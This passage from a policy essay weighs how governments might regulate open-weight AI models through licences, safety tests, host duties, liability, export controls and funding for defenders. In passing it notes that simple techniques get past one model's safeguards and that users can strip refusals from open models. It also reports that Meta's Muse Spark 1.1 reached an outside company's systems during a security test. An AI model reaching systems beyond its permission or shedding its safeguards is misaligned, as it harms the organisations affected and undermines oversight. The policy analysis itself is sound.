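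Some opponents of restrictions worry more about China's influence. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that developers in cities such as Jakarta and Nairobi will use the Chinese models already available rather than wait for Washington to settle its policies. Sharma thinks dependence comes mainly from the chips, cloud services and training programmes around the models, and from needing the next release, while the weights alone create little dependence because anyone can keep a copy.

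Anthropic's researchers have warned that simple techniques get past GLM-5.3's safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that current rules aren't equipped for models that can't be withdrawn once released, but it rejects a simple choice between open and closed. Uren opposes a ban on foreign open models but expects them to become capable of attacks like the one on Hugging Face soon.

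OpenAI signed the July letter, but Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in more advanced ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that this misunderstands how markets create value. Ball's objection is about how progress is funded and has little to do with hacking.

Critics suspect that closed laboratories want restrictions to get rid of cheaper rivals. *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (Bolt, 2026) makes this accusation. Uren cites an unnamed source, described by Axios as close to the Trump administration, who says leading labs or their allies lobby for a ban every few months. Supporters of openness have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft and Hugging Face host them. The government tests by AISI and CAISI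 are a better guide to the danger because neither body sells models.

### Rules for releasing a model

The proposals below differ in whether they can affect a foreign developer and whether they still work after people have downloaded the weights.

| Proposal | Can it reach a foreign developer? | Can it reach a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for publishing weights | Only through the developer's own government or its wish to sell in the country | No |
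| Safety tests before release | Only if access to a market depends on passing | No |
| Export controls on weights | Only in the developer's own country | No |
| Export controls on chips | Yes, before or during training | No |
| Duties on hosts and cloud providers | Indirectly, by closing off customers | Only if it runs on a rented server |
| Liability for harm | Only if it has money or business in the country | No, but businesses may stop using it |
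| Funding for defenders | It doesn't need to | It helps against attacks with any copy |

American licences would have little effect on attackers unless they also limited Chinese models. The best American open models are months behind the Chinese ones, so a rule covering only American models would mostly restrict models that attackers don't need.

Licensing might also conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. In 2000, a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. Weights differ from source code because they are billions of numbers that no person reads. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections either way. *Responsibility follows control* would let the government block a release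 only if it had extraordinary evidence and rules on products and their use couldn't prevent a serious danger in time.

Safety testing is a less drastic option than a ban. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring all models, including Chinese open ones, to pass safety tests before entering the American market. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, similarly argues against the reported exemption of open-weight models from the government's review. Meta tested its closed Muse Spark 1.1, which reached an outside company's systems during a security test, and plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should excuse the newer model from review.

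A common objection is that users can remove any safeguards that pass the tests. MacCarthy answers that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, but the comparison is weak because a closed model's developer can still watch for misuse and close accounts. A better answer is that testers can measure an open model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A government would then know what an attacker could get from the release, and defenders would have some warning. AISI's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, by contrast, came out only after the weights were released.

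### Hosts, cloud providers and liability

MacCarthy also argues that a ban on models that fail the tests would be enforceable, because most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. This argument is stronger for big models than for small ones. Few people can afford the hardware to run Kimi K3.1 Pro themselves, so most users depend on a company that governments can regulate. A model that fits on a home computer is easy to copy and run without such a company.

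Even a big model can escape an American ban if a foreign company hosts it. MacCarthy accepts this and attributes the enforcement problem to companies beyond the reach of American law, not to open weights themselves. MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China on narrow, shared dangers. That could help against criminals, but China has less reason to help stop espionage like Vapor Panda's, which American investigators link to China.

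Governments could also impose duties on hosts that are narrower than a ban, such as identifying customers, keeping logs and acting on reports of misuse. Since many intruders seem to use hosted models, this might affect more attackers than any rule on downloads. It would expose defenders' requests to monitoring, though the hospital could still run a model itself. *Open Models, Closed Minds* also recommends looking to the companies that provide access to models.

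According to Sharma, the administration was reportedly considering an executive order in the summer of 2026 that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. A company that could be sued over what a model's users do would probably stop hosting the model rather than monitor its use. Intruders could then move to a foreign host more easily than a hospital could.

Johnson reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favours holding developers liable for what they build. This could work for Anthropic or OpenAI, which have money and offices in the United States. Victims would have much more trouble collecting from Moonshot, and might not be able to identify the developer of an anonymous fork. They would also have to show that the model caused the damage, which is difficult when attackers mostly use familiar weaknesses that older tools can exploit too.

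### Where export controls can work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so controls on published weights come too late, and export controls can reduce the risk only at the right chokepoints. Just Security has similarly argued that controls on open models would leak and would do nothing about domestic misuse.

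One earlier chokepoint is the decision to publish. The Chinese government controls that decision for the leading open models, and its draft could delay or prevent a release, which no American rule can do. The other is the supply of chips for training. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires overseas data centres to have a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide significant computing to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule also requires licences to export the chips to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore.

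Chip controls can slow the training of new models, but they have no effect on models already published. They also do little to stop people from running models. According to Sharma, eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's spring 2026 release working on their hardware the day it came out.

American officials have also threatened to put Moonshot on the Entity List, which would restrict what American companies can sell to it. The threat followed accusations that Moonshot had trained its model on answers from American models, not accusations that it had helped hackers. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected those accusations, as CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* records. A listing could make it harder for Moonshot to train its next model, but it wouldn't stop anyone from using Kimi's weights.

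### Paying for defence

Public funding helps defenders whichever model an attacker uses. For example, security specialists have proposed regional response teams. Keeping two people on duty around the clock would take 336 hours a week. At $60 an hour, that would cost about $1.05 million a year, or $21,000 per clinic if 50 clinics shared the team.

A clinic that would lose $100,000 in a serious break-in would save money only if the team lowered its yearly chance of one by 21 percentage points, so few clinics would pay for the team themselves. The case for public funding depends on harm that a clinic doesn't bear, such as harm to patients whose treatment stops and attacks on other organisations through its systems. Funding would also leave capable models available to everyone, including the hospital.
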